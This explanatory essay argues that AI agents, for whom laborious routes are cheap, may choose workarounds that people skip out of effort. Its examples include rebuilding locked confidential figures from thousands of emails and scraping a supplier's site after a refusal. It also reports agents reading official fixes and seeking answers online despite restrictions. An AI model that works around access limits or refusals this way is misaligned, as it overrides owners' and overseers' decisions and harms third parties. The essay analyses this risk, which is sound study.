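# Effort cost and misalignment: why an AI system may take a route that a person would find too laborious

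## What is effort for a person, and what is it for an AI agent?

Effort cost is the time, strain, computation or money that a way of getting something done requires. People weigh it constantly, mostly without noticing, and dismiss many courses of action as too laborious before considering whether they are right or wrong. AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own also use time, computation and money, but this may have little influence on what they do. This matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A system could aim for exactly the result its user wants and still reach it by a method that the user would have found too laborious to consider, and would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

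Suppose an analyst has to finish a sales summary by the evening but doesn't have permission to open the folder with the March figures. Every order in March also produced a confirmation email in a shared mailbox, so the analyst could rebuild the figures by reading about four thousand emails. Hardly any analyst would do this. Most would write to the folder's owner and leave a gap in the table. An AI agent with the same assignment and the same mailbox could get through the emails in minutes, and might well do it. If the owner locked the folder because the figures were confidential until the annual meeting, the agent would reveal figures that the analyst would have left out because rebuilding them was too much work, even though both were only trying to finish the summary.

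Writing to the owner is one way to deal with the task, and reading the mailbox is another. Reading the mailbox is a workaround because it goes around the obstacle instead of stopping at it, and it is a much longer route than the one the analyst's manager had in mind.

### Agents, training and specifications

An agent is an AI model that acts in steps, using tools, until it judges a task done or stops. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Software around the model treats some of that text as commands, such as to run a program or search a mailbox. It returns the result as text, and the model picks its next step. *KLong* (2026), a paper on training agents for very long tasks, distinguishes agents from question-answering systems by this loop, in which an agent interacts with its surroundings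 over many turns and bases each decision on feedback.

Developers train such a model in two main stages. It first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. From this text it picks up knowledge and the way people talk about work, including how long they think tasks take. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a test or a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on whether a program passes its tests, a passing attempt of three hundred steps gets the same score as a passing attempt of ten. Developers can subtract points for longer attempts, but they have to decide how many.

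The scores, instructions, tests and rules for a task make up its specification, which is all the information an AI system is given about what is wanted. Specifications leave a lot out. For example, a manager wouldn't think to forbid an analyst from reconstructing a locked file from four thousand emails, because the manager wouldn't expect anyone to try.

### Why people avoid mental work

The analyst's reluctance is an example of what the psychologist Clark Hull called the "law of less work" in 1943: when two courses of action bring the same reward, an organism gradually learns to take the less laborious one. Hull meant physical work. Others assumed that the law also held for thinking, but Kool, McGuire and colleagues could find no direct test of that assumption, so they ran one, reported in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010).

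Forty-three people each made 500 choices between two decks of cards on a screen. Each chosen card showed a blue or purple digit. If the digit was blue, they had to say whether it was below five; if it was purple, whether it was even. In one deck, the colour matched the previous card's 90% of the time. In the other, it matched only 10% of the time, so people had to switch rules much more often. Nobody told them about this difference, but they chose the deck with fewer switches on 68% of trials, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the other deck.

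The experiment ruled out three other explanations for choosing the easy deck. The experimenters had told participants that the session would last an hour regardless, so they could not expect to leave early by picking easy cards. Fourteen people made errors at a higher rate on the easy deck but still chose it 80% of the time, so fear of mistakes does not explain the result. Nor were participants simply guessing what the experimenters hoped to see, since the twelve who never noticed a difference between the decks chose the easy one 71% of the time. In a later experiment in the series, sixteen people chose between easy and harder subtraction problems, and 73% of the time they picked the easy ones, which needed no carrying.

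The stakes were very low. Participants took roughly a third of a second longer per card with the harder deck, nothing bad could happen to them, and they received course credit or a small payment either way.

The finding has held up in a much larger sample. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people did a similar task and chose the easier option 65% of the time. But participants in *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* were largely indifferent when the two levels of difficulty were close, and some preferred the harder one.

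Whether thinking feels bad is a separate question. David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, pooled 170 studies and found that people were more frustrated by tasks they rated as more mentally demanding. Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, object that the questionnaire item measured difficulty more than intensity of thought, and that the studies may have left out thinking that people choose to do. That objection seems fair, but for assigned work like the analyst's, it is safer to assume that people will avoid mental effort. They can go to some lengths to do so. *Bumpy ride ahead* describes an experiment by Vogel and colleagues in which people accepted pain to get out of mental effort.

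Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, put this kind of choice into a formula. By "control" they mean whatever keeps a person on a goal against distraction or habit, as when someone has to name the ink colour of the word GREEN printed in red. A control signal has an identity (name the ink, ignore the word) and an intensity (how hard to concentrate). Its expected value is

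EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

The sum adds up the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the signal and the present situation. The last term is the cost of the control itself, which rises with intensity. On this account, the brain chooses the available signal with the highest expected value. For the analyst, the mailbox route has a good chance of producing a complete table, but it takes hours of close attention, which makes the cost term large, so sending a note to the folder's owner has a higher expected value.

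Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, tested the theory and found that people used more cognitive control when success earned a larger reward and when the reward depended more on their effort. Shenhav and colleagues also attributed the calculation to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. This attribution is less certain, since Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*, report that neuroscientists still disagree about what the region does.

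### What a route costs an agent

An agent's choices don't necessarily include a term like Cost(signal). Its routes still use up resources, however. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these into an internal budget, mainly the tokens that the model generates, and an external budget, the money, time or stock that the agent's actions commit. Somebody has to provide these resources, but the agent often can't see how much it has used.

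| What a route uses | Who pays | What the agent can usually observe |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The user or company that runs the agent | The text itself, but no running count unless the software supplies one |
| Running time | Whoever is waiting for the result | Only time stamps, or a clock it can consult |
| Money | The account holder | Only prices and totals that appear in its text |
| Tool calls | The account holder, and the owners of the services that handle the calls | Each call and its result, though often not the price |
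| Parallel copies | The account holder, once for each copy | The copies it starts, though often not what each one uses |

A long route takes more computation than its number of steps suggests, because the model has to process the accumulated history again at each step. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measured this on software repair tasks. Many models now let the user choose an effort setting, which governs how much computation the model uses. Raising it from low to very high for GPT-5.6-sol increased the average run from 14.7 model calls to 28.4, and the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24, on tasks that the model solved at every setting. Even the higher cost is small compared with an hour of a programmer's pay. If the work divides neatly, ten copies of a model running in parallel use about as many tokens in total as one copy doing the whole job, but they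 finish in about a tenth of the time. A person who wanted to divide the work the same way would have to persuade nine colleagues to help.

Developers can show an agent how much of its budget it has used, but the agent may still exceed it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a tracker that writes the used and remaining budget for each tool into the agent's text at every round. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), strong models frequently exceeded their budgets through repeated retries and fruitless exploration, even though they received a budget update after every tool call. Models also misjudge their own running time.

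Tokens do resemble human effort in one respect. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compared the number of reasoning tokens that two models used on six kinds of task with the time people took, and found a correlation of about 0.89 between the averages. Six kinds of task are not many, but the result suggests that roughly the same problems may take more work for both models and people. That work can still be far more burdensome for one than for the other.

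### Boredom and fatigue

People also give up because they are bored or tired. Neither state has an established counterpart in an AI model, though some model behaviour resembles them. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. Repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, got lower ratings than coding, and a model offered two tasks tended to pick the one it had rated higher. Nahum and colleagues caution that the ratings imply no inner experience. A model that learned from human writing might produce them simply because people find counting dull. Unlike Kool's card players, who leaned towards the easy deck, a more recent model tended to prefer harder tasks. *Task Preferences*, a summary of tests that Anthropic ran on its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model's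 preferences correlated with difficulty more strongly than those of any other model in the comparison.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports the closest thing to fatigue in an AI agent. Its experimenters kept a coding agent running for tens of hours, and after a few hours it became less active and often fell into idling loops. Restarting the session every hour, with the agent's notes saved in files, helped. A person cannot get rid of tiredness that way, and the agent's trouble probably came from the long history it was working from. In *Chatsparent*, Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues (2026) describe "cognitive fatigue" in language models, but they mean a gradual loss of coherence in long outputs, which makes the work worse without giving the model a reason to avoid it.

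Boredom and fatigue also make people stop, whereas developers have to build a limit into an agent. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports a search of 6,549 agent projects for endless loops, which found 68 confirmed faults in 47 projects. One program kept asking its model for a plan until the reply was in a readable format, with no limit on the number of attempts. Such faults were rare, affecting fewer than one project in a hundred, but it is hard to imagine a person making the same mistake.

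### Laborious tasks as a test

Economists who study effort need tasks that people find laborious, so that performance shows how hard someone is willing to work. In *Artificial effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these tasks to 23 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model did each task 20 times, and only an exact answer counted.

| Task | Average accuracy of the 23 models |
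|---|---|
| Add three numbers of up to three digits | 100% |
| Find the two numbers in a grid that sum to 10 | 97.6% |
| Decode digits into letters with a key | 94.1% |
| Continue a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Transcribe distorted text | 77.4% |
| Copy a string of special characters | 37.0% |
| Count the zeros in a table of 150 digits | 27.2% |
| Complete a small sudoku | 25.0% |

Price hardly mattered, since GPT-5.4, one of the two most accurate models at 82.5%, cost about one cent per answer, and Belotti and colleagues use 25 cents per correct answer as a conservative estimate of what online experiments pay people. They marked any answer over 2,048 tokens as wrong, counting the model's reasoning. Several reasoning models scored zero on both the counting task and the sudoku, and some of them may have failed because they reached this limit.

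The experimenters also tried offering money. Average accuracy was 68.6% when they promised 50 cents per correct answer in the instructions and 68.1% when they ruled out payment, a difference well within chance. Accuracy also stayed flat over the 20 repetitions, whereas people usually improve with practice or tire. This is weak evidence about fatigue, because each repetition was a new query with no memory of the last, unlike a step in the middle of an agent's long task.

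A language model's effort can vary, even though a promise of money did not change accuracy. Belotti and colleagues conclude too much from that result when they say that models "have no effort margin to adjust" and are in effect always trying their hardest. Nahum and colleagues found that telling models a task was meaningless led to shorter and worse answers. Users can also change a model's effort through the effort setting. Sun and colleagues found that, among tasks a model could solve at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

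The effort setting also changed the routes agents took. Some of the software repair tasks came with a project history that contained the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at very high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model at very high effort still tried to find an answer online on 68.2% of tasks, although the restrictions blocked every attempt.

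## How can the same goal lead to a different route when effort costs differ?

If a laborious route suddenly becomes easy, people may take it without wanting anything they didn't want before. An AI agent that reads four thousand emails where an analyst would write a note may likewise want nothing that the analyst doesn't want. No single author appears to have set out this argument in full, but several have stated parts of it, and the parts fit together like this:

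1. People and AI agents tend to choose the route whose expected benefits exceed its costs by the most, as far as they can judge.
2. Many long routes cost an agent far less than they would cost a person, or the agent gives the cost less weight.
3. Some of these routes harm someone or break a rule.
4. People often avoid such a route because it is too much work, and might take it if it were easy.
5. The people who write specifications rarely forbid routes that they don't expect anyone to take.
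6. An agent may therefore take a harmful route that a person would avoid, even if it wants the same result and cares just as much about the harm.

### Where the premises come from

There is good evidence that people balance benefits against effort. For example, Frömer and colleagues found that people concentrate harder when success brings a larger reward. It is more of an assumption that AI agents do the same. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) cite experiments in which language models behaved as if they were maximising expected benefit, but they also cite work that casts doubt on whether models have stable preferences, and they consider the evidence insufficient. The argument requires only that effort deters AI agents less than it deters people, not that the agents are perfect maximisers.

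Writing about bloated software in *The peril of laziness lost*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) says, "Work costs nothing to an LLM" (large language model). He starts from Larry Wall's remark that laziness is one of a programmer's virtues. A lazy programmer who needs the same calculation in ten places will think hard about how to write it once and reuse it, because that saves work later. This also helps everyone who has to read or change the program afterwards. A language model has no future time of its own to save, so Cantrill expects it to keep adding code for as long as people let it.

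His example is a newsletter site by the investor Garry Tan, who had boasted of producing 37,000 lines of code a day with language models. Another engineer examined the site and found that a single visit loaded several sets of testing code, a text editor and eight versions of the same logo, one of which was an empty file.

Taken literally, Cantrill's claim is false, since somebody pays for the tokens. One badly built website is also weak evidence about language models in general. He doesn't discuss harm or misalignment, but his account of laziness is relevant to both. Programmers who wanted to save their own time also protected other people from bad code, whether or not they cared about those people. If a language model writes the code, that protection depends on how much weight the model gives to those people's interests.

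Hadfield and Koh make a similar observation but are more optimistic about what follows from it. They write that most people have "an inherent dislike for work", whereas developers might be able to design an agent's rewards so that it doesn't shirk. Companies could then need much less monitoring than they do with human staff, and could grow larger. Hadfield and Koh add that agents may be harder to control for other reasons, including alignment problems. An employer who no longer has to check that the work is getting done may therefore still need to check how agents are doing it.

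The claim that effort keeps people from doing harm has support from outside computing. In *Levels of Friction*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that many institutions rely on things being annoying to do. A shop can accept almost any refund request because few customers would bother to ask without a good reason. Courts can cope with the number of lawsuits because suing is slow and expensive. Employers could once read the applications they received because applying was tedious, but Mowshowitz writes that in software, applications written with AI have already made public job portals useless. His examples are useful here because he is describing people who use AI to do things they were already willing to do. The applicants' concern for the employer's time presumably didn't change when applying became easy.

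People may also overlook their own ambitions because pursuing them would take too much effort. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts conversations with people who said they had no great plans for the world. They were asked what they would do with a genie that reliably gave them what they wanted and warned them of side effects, and whether they would at least consider wiping out malaria. A forum post, *Laziness in AI*, makes a similar point about power. More money and influence would help with almost any goal, yet most people don't spend their lives acquiring them. The post attributes this to love of comfort, fear of hard work and complacency rather than a lack of intelligence.

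None of these writers compares a person with an agent that cares equally about the harm, so that comparison and the conclusion that depends on it are reconstructions.

### A formula for choosing a route

The comparison is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose that a person or an agent gives each route a score and takes the route with the highest:

score = (chance of success × value of success) − effort cost − (harm weight × harm)

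Apart from the harm term, this closely resembles the formula by Shenhav and colleagues for the expected value of control.

The harm weight is how much the person or agent counts damage to others, or a broken rule, against a route. At a weight of 1, a dollar of damage to a stranger counts as much as a dollar of effort, and at 0 it doesn't count at all. Someone who would never break a certain rule effectively puts an infinite weight on breaking it.

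*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), an economic model of firms that use AI agents, gives the agent and the person the same harm weight to test whether a difference in effort cost is enough by itself to lead them to different routes. The paper draws on earlier alignment research for the point that the rewards for an agent's task may ignore consequences that matter to people. The agent's harm weight could therefore be very low, but the argument doesn't rely on this.

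### Copying 40,000 web pages

Suppose a table of a supplier's product data is worth $500 to a company. Somebody could ask the supplier for it, which costs $10 and works 90% of the time. Or they could copy the data from the 40,000 pages of the supplier's website. That always works, but the extra traffic does $50 of harm to the site.

An employee who spends 20 seconds on each page would need about 222 hours, which comes to $6,667 at $30 an hour. An AI agent can do the copying for $20. Asking costs the same for both of them, and both have a harm weight of 0.5. Asking scores

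0.9 × 500 − 10 = 440

Copying by hand scores

500 − 6,667 − 0.5 × 50 = −6,192

For the agent, copying scores

500 − 20 − 0.5 × 50 = 455

So the person asks and the agent copies. They put the same value on the table and care equally about the site. The choices change with the harm weight as follows:

| Harm weight of both | Asking | Copying by hand | Copying by agent | Person's choice | Agent's choice |
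|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 440 | −6,167 | 480 | Ask | Copy |
| 0.5 | 440 | −6,192 | 455 | Ask | Copy |
| 0.8 | 440 | −6,207 | 440 | Ask | Either |
| 1 | 440 | −6,217 | 430 | Ask | Ask |

The agent also asks when its harm weight is above 0.8. The person asks at every weight, including zero, because copying would take them 222 hours of work, so their asking isn't evidence of how much they care about the site. Both count only half of the harm they would do, which is too little to stop them when copying takes little work. Somebody who saw only the two choices might well conclude that the agent cared less.

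The employee would also choose copying if it cost them less. At a harm weight of 0.5, copying beats asking whenever it costs less than $35. If a colleague gave the employee a program that did the copying for $20, the employee's score for copying would also be 455, and they would run it. They could also hand the job to an agent. Laziness may keep people from doing a long job themselves, but it also gives them a reason to have someone else do it. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It makes a similar point about a very lazy person who gets the chance to create a hard-working servant.

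The numbers are invented, and the agent only slightly prefers copying. If the supplier answered 94% of requests, asking would score 460 and the agent would ask. The example also needs a very large difference in cost, because the agent has to be about 190 times cheaper than the person to get from $6,667 to below $35.

Measured differences for ordinary work are smaller. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same tasks from a range of occupations. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents running on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both now old models, cost $0.94 and $2.39. The GPT-4o agent therefore cost about 1/26 as much as a person. At that ratio, copying the pages would cost the agent about $250, so it would ask the supplier.

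A ratio of 190 is plausible for the copying job because the job is repetitive. An agent can write a short program once and run it 40,000 times, which it can't do with most office work. If the argument is right, an agent's choices should differ most from a person's when a route has many similar steps, such as trying every password on a list or going through every message in a mailbox.

#### What happens after a refusal

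So far, the person and the agent have had to pick one route. Usually they could ask first and copy only if the supplier says no. For the agent, this plan scores better than copying at once:

440 + 0.1 × 455 = 485.5

Given time, even this agent would start by asking the supplier for the table. In nine cases out of ten it would get the table and do no harm. In the tenth case, the supplier refuses. Giving up has a value of 0 for both the person and the agent, but copying by hand has a value of −6,192 for the person and 455 for the agent, so the person gives up and the agent copies.

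Caring more about the site doesn't help much at this point. With a harm weight of 1, copying still scores 430, and the agent would prefer to give up only if the weight were above 9.6. An agent that counted the supplier's refusal as a rule against copying might stop, but only if that rule and the damage together counted for more than $480. A person would often naturally give up after a refusal, but an agent with an easy workaround has a reason to stop only if it gives the refusal enough weight.

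#### When the extra work does damage

Making work easier is often good. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) includes a formal model of work that people leave undone because it isn't worth the effort. Once AI can do the work at a cost below its benefit, the work gets done and society gains the difference. (The welfare loss in the title comes from AI models that get worse by training on AI-generated material.) The formal model leaves out harm to third parties, which can cancel the gain.

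In the copying example, the agent's choice wastes only $10 if the harm to the site is counted in full, because copying is then worth $430 and asking $440. But the agent's score counts harm only after multiplying it by the harm weight. If the harm were $500 and the agent and the person both had a harm weight of 0.05, copying would still score 455 and the agent would still copy, while the person would still write to the supplier. The agent's choice would then leave the company and the supplier $460 worse off in total than asking would.

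### Lower cost, misjudged cost and ignored cost

The agent in the example copies the pages because copying really is cheap for it. Another agent might copy them because it underestimates the cost, or because it knows the cost but gives it little weight. Suppose the supplier's website limits how fast anyone can load pages, so the agent has to keep retrying and copying actually costs $300.

| Difference in effort | Real cost | Cost the agent expects | Share of cost it counts | Its score for copying | Score with the real cost counted in full |
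|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | $20 | $20 | 100% | 455 | 455 |
| Misjudged cost | $300 | $20 | 100% | 455 | 175 |
| Ignored cost | $300 | $300 | 5% | 460 | 175 |

An agent that expects to pay $20 and ends up paying $300 has made a mistake by its own standards, because it would have asked the supplier if it had known. An agent can also overestimate the effort. If it expected the copying to take 222 hours, as it would take a person, it would write to the supplier even though copying was cheap. People make such mistakes too, for example when they don't know that a short program could do a tedious job for them.

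An agent that counts only 5% of the real cost makes the same choice even when it knows the full amount. For that agent, asking scores 449.5 and copying scores 460, so it copies, spending $300 of its user's money to avoid a 10% chance of failure. This hurts the user directly, in addition to harming the site.

*Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression* similarly separates the amount of mental effort from its cost per unit. Its model multiplies the two, so two people's costs can differ because one has less to do or because one minds each unit less.

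In real agents, it is harder to tell why a route takes more effort than necessary. The models that Sun and colleagues tested did more work at high effort settings even on tasks they could solve at low effort, and they didn't return to the efficient route they had found at the lower setting. With reasoning switched off, the models took more steps to finish. This extra work is equally consistent with an agent that gives little weight to effort, one that misjudges how hard the task is, or one that never estimates the effort required.

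Computation is expensive, so developers want their models to take its cost into account. Fortune (2026) reports that human reviewers, whose ratings developers use in training, tended to prefer longer answers because they looked more thorough, which taught models to write longer answers. Developers often reward brevity as well to save money, but if they reward it too much, models start to do less than users asked. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that models learn to solve problems without using too much computation "for obvious economic reasons".

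This is a good reason to doubt that an agent's effort cost is zero, but it doesn't remove the difference in the copying example. A developer who trains an agent to be thrifty teaches it to weigh computation at roughly its price. Copying 40,000 pages costs $20, so even an agent that counted every cent would still copy them.

### Is dislike of effort itself a value?

One could object that the argument tacitly assumes a difference in values. The analyst who would rather not read four thousand emails wants an easy evening as well as a finished summary, while the agent's only goal is the summary. If disliking effort is part of what the analyst values, the two never had the same values, so it makes no sense to attribute their behavior to effort rather than values.

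Economists have long treated effort in this way. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes the standard case, in which a worker bears the effort of a job while the employer receives the benefit. If the employer can't observe how hard the worker tries, it is rational for the worker to cut corners. This conflict of interests, called moral hazard, exists only because effort is unpleasant or costly for the worker. *Laziness in AI* likewise counts laziness as part of a person's motivation. If a dislike of work can put a worker's interests in conflict with an employer's, it seems odd to leave it out when comparing a person with an AI agent.

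In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed to assume that people everywhere have much the same preferences, and to explain differences in their behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. These prices include "shadow prices" as well as shop prices. A household produces most of what it wants from goods, time and skill, and the shadow price of something is what it costs the household to produce it.

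People who listen to a lot of good music tend to want more of it. Stigler and Becker say this happens because practice makes each hour of listening more rewarding, while the usual explanation is that people's taste has changed. In their account, the shadow price of enjoying music has fallen, so people consume more of it with the same preferences as before.

The person and the agent in the copying example also face different shadow prices for the same table. The employee's $6,667 is the value of 222 hours of other work and doesn't include any dislike of copying. If the employee also hated copying enough to want another $20 an hour for it, that distaste would add about $4,444, but the employee would ask the supplier even without it. Someone who loved copying would probably do the same, unless they loved it enough to give up most of their wages. The agent gives up very little by comparison,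 because the company can run another copy of it for other work.

Disliking one's own effort is also different from disliking effort in general. An employee who gives an agent a boring job usually wants to avoid the boredom, and would be annoyed if the agent declined because the job was boring. The employee doesn't want the agent to share this dislike, so an agent that lacks it isn't going against the employee's wishes.

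Other work supports the idea that agents with the same goals can behave differently. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that, in economic theory, someone who delegates a task can get an unwanted result even from a delegate with identical incentives, if the two have different information. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) proves something similar for a person and an AI agent who share the same rewards. For example, an assistant's task may end when a dissatisfied user leaves, while the user still has to deal with the disruption its answer caused. The best choice for the agent can then differ from the best choice for the user. The difference in both cases comes from the agent's circumstances rather than from effort.

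The reply rests on an assumption that Stigler and Becker acknowledge nobody can prove directly. They recommend it because they find it useful. The reply also doesn't cover every case of human effort. The card players in the experiments by Kool and colleagues had to stay for an hour whichever deck they chose, so choosing the easy deck didn't free any time. They seem to have simply preferred easier thinking, which looks like a taste.

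The objection therefore holds in only some cases. If a route really takes the agent less effort than it would take a person, the two differ in their circumstances, and it makes sense to contrast effort with values. If the agent misjudges how much effort or money a route takes, they differ in their beliefs. But if the agent knows it is spending $300 of its user's money and gives that little weight, its values do differ from those of a user who would count every dollar, and the objection holds.

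Even where the contrast holds, effort explains only part of the agent's choice. The agent copies the pages because copying costs it less than $35 and because it counts only half of the harm. If either of these changed enough, it would write to the supplier. Counting only half of the harm is as much a fault in the person's values as in the agent's, although only the agent acts on it. If a developer gave an agent exactly the values of the person it works for, the agent would therefore still copy the pages, even if it asked first and copied only after the supplier refused. As long as copying takes little effort, the agent will give up after a refusal only if it cares more about the site, or about the refusal itself, than the person needed to.

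## Where do a model's judgements of effort come from, and how accurate are they?

The agent in the copying example knew that copying would cost $20. Real agents have to guess how much effort a route will take, and a bad guess can change what they do.

A model can learn to judge effort from what people have written about their work and from how its developers rewarded or penalised long attempts in training, but either source can mislead it.

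### Estimates learned from human writing

A model learns which durations go with which kinds of work by learning to predict text such as programmers' posts saying a feature took them two weeks, or project plans that allow four days for a database change. When a user asks how long a job will take, the model will therefore probably give roughly the same answer a person would have given. A coding agent may estimate three weeks for a new feature and then finish it the same day.

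To correct the figure, the agent would have to know how much faster it is than a person. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, points out that a model can learn how long people take and can get the current time from software, but can't observe its own speed. The same 200 tokens of code might take four seconds to generate on a data-centre chip and twenty on a home computer, and the model can't tell which from the text.

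The right correction also depends on the job. The agents in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* were eight or nine times as fast as people. An agent that divided every human duration by nine would expect the 222 hours of copying to take about 25 hours, but a short program might finish it in two or three.

Human writing probably contains the least information about routes that people find too laborious, because people mostly write about work that somebody did. Hardly anyone has rebuilt a locked spreadsheet from four thousand emails, for example, so a model may have little evidence of how much effort that would take, except remarks that it would take forever.

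### Rewards and penalties for long work

Reinforcement learning can distort a model's judgement of effort in a different way, because it teaches the model to work for about as long as doing so raises its score. If the scoring penalises work too heavily or too lightly, the model will learn to stop too early or continue for too long.

Suppose a correct answer is worth $5 to a user and earns the model one point in training. Tokens cost one cent per thousand. The model can guess quickly, work carefully or search exhaustively:

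| Route | Tokens | Chance of success | Average score, correctness only | Average score with a penalty of 0.05 points per 1,000 tokens | Average net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick guess | 2,000 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.50 | $2.98 |
| Careful work | 15,000 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.20 | $4.60 |
| Exhaustive search | 500,000 | 96% | 0.96 | −24.04 | −$0.20 |

The user would want careful work. Training that rewards only correctness favours the exhaustive search, which costs more than the answer is worth. Adding the penalty favours the quick guess, because the penalty is equivalent to 25 cents per thousand tokens, 25 times the real price. A penalty of 0.002 points per thousand tokens would match the real price, but only for answers worth $5. For an answer worth $500, it would be equivalent to a dollar per thousand tokens.

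Developers have run into problems when they penalise token use too heavily. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), training collapsed under two versions of a length penalty, as the model learned to write very short, broken-off answers and its accuracy fell to zero. A fixed token budget caused no collapse because the model was not penalised for tokens within the budget, but this also gave it no reason to use fewer.

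*HMPO* (2026) uses a subtler design, multiplying a score for correctness by a score for brevity, so a wrong answer earns nothing however short it is. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a length penalty that is larger for questions the model usually gets right and smaller for hard ones. It also describes a scheme in which a wrong answer earns more than a correct one that runs over the target length. That scheme gives a model an incentive to give up on a long task even when it could finish it.

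Developers can also reward models for working a long time. *Timely Machine* (2026) trains models under a time limit that includes both generating text and waiting for tools. According to *AgentTime* (2026), this training rewards models for using all their time. That may be sensible when the user has set the time aside, but a model could come to treat stopping early as a loss. Persistence, a trained tendency to keep trying after failure instead of stopping or asking, could arise in a similar way. OpenAI has described this tendency in its own agents.

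A model can become good at its tasks without developing a sense of budget. *Engagement Process* (2026) compared models rewarded only for correct answers within a requested length with models rewarded for any correct answer. It cautions that a model can be highly accurate when length is unlimited and still ignore a budget.

Most of these rewards don't require the model to estimate how long a task will take. They change how long it works, but may barely change what it says about its work. A model could therefore keep giving the time a person would need, while choosing its actions based on a quite different judgement of the effort involved.

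### How long do agents expect to take?

Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them, then had them do the tasks and timed them. The tasks included writing, summarising, debugging and answering questions. The easiest was to write a program that prints a greeting, and one of the hardest was to write one that searches text for patterns. Most tasks took between one and 90 seconds.

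A second test was to predict which of two tasks would take longer. Random pairs were too easy, so Garikaparthi put together 26 harder pairs. In 11 of these, the task that looked harder was quicker. For example, a programming task labelled "hard" took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle labelled "medium" took 10.1.

| Model | Median ratio of estimated to actual time | Correlation between estimated and actual time | Misleading pairs ordered correctly, out of 11 |
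|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 | 6 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 5 |

The estimates were four to seven times too long only for the two OpenAI models, though Garikaparthi's summary gives that figure for estimates in general. The two small open models usually guessed too low, and their guesses were not reliably correlated with the actual times. OLMo3 overestimated easy tasks and underestimated hard ones.

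GPT-5's score of 2 out of 11 (18%) is the most quoted result. Garikaparthi takes it to mean that the model judged time by how complicated a task looked, which may be right, but the evidence is weak. The other three models scored close to half. A model guessing at random would score 2 or lower about 3% of the time, and if four models guessed independently, the chance that at least one would score that low is about one in eight.

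The models' estimates weren't much more accurate after they had finished a task. GPT-4o estimated that tasks which took it 8 seconds had taken 42. Garikaparthi also tested six longer jobs in which the models used tools, such as building a web page or cleaning up old code. Estimates made beforehand were wrong by a factor of five to ten. Afterwards, GPT-4o underestimated some of these jobs, though it had overestimated the short tasks, and put ten-minute jobs at 30 seconds.

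These models are now old, but newer agents make similar mistakes on much longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild existing programs from the documentation and a working copy, without seeing the original code. Before starting, each estimated how many minutes it would need.

| Agent | Average estimate | Average actual time | Estimates within a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99 minutes | 85 minutes | 64% |
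| GPT-5.5 | 72 minutes | 17.5 minutes | 1% |

Claude and GPT-5.5 both tended to guess around an hour and a half, whatever the program, and Claude's runs happened to last about that long. This is probably why Claude seems much the better judge. When one job took ten times as long as another, Claude's estimate was only about 1.7 times as long, and GPT-5.5's about 1.5 times. On runs it finished in under 25 minutes, Claude overestimated by about as much as GPT-5.5 did.

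The estimates of two later models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, seem to allow for the models being faster than people, but not by enough. Both models gave figures three to four times as long when the question was about a skilled professional instead of themselves. Yet on a broad set of tasks that they completed successfully, Fable 5 overestimated its own time by a factor of about 3, and Sol by a factor of about 10. The worst errors were on short tasks, and the estimates for some long ones were about right.

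### Why token estimates are too low

Agents make the opposite mistake when they estimate how many tokens a task will take. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, tested eight models on 500 software repair tasks. The models could look through the code and run commands before estimating, but every model tended to underestimate, and the correlation between estimated and actual tokens was never above 0.39. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the repair.

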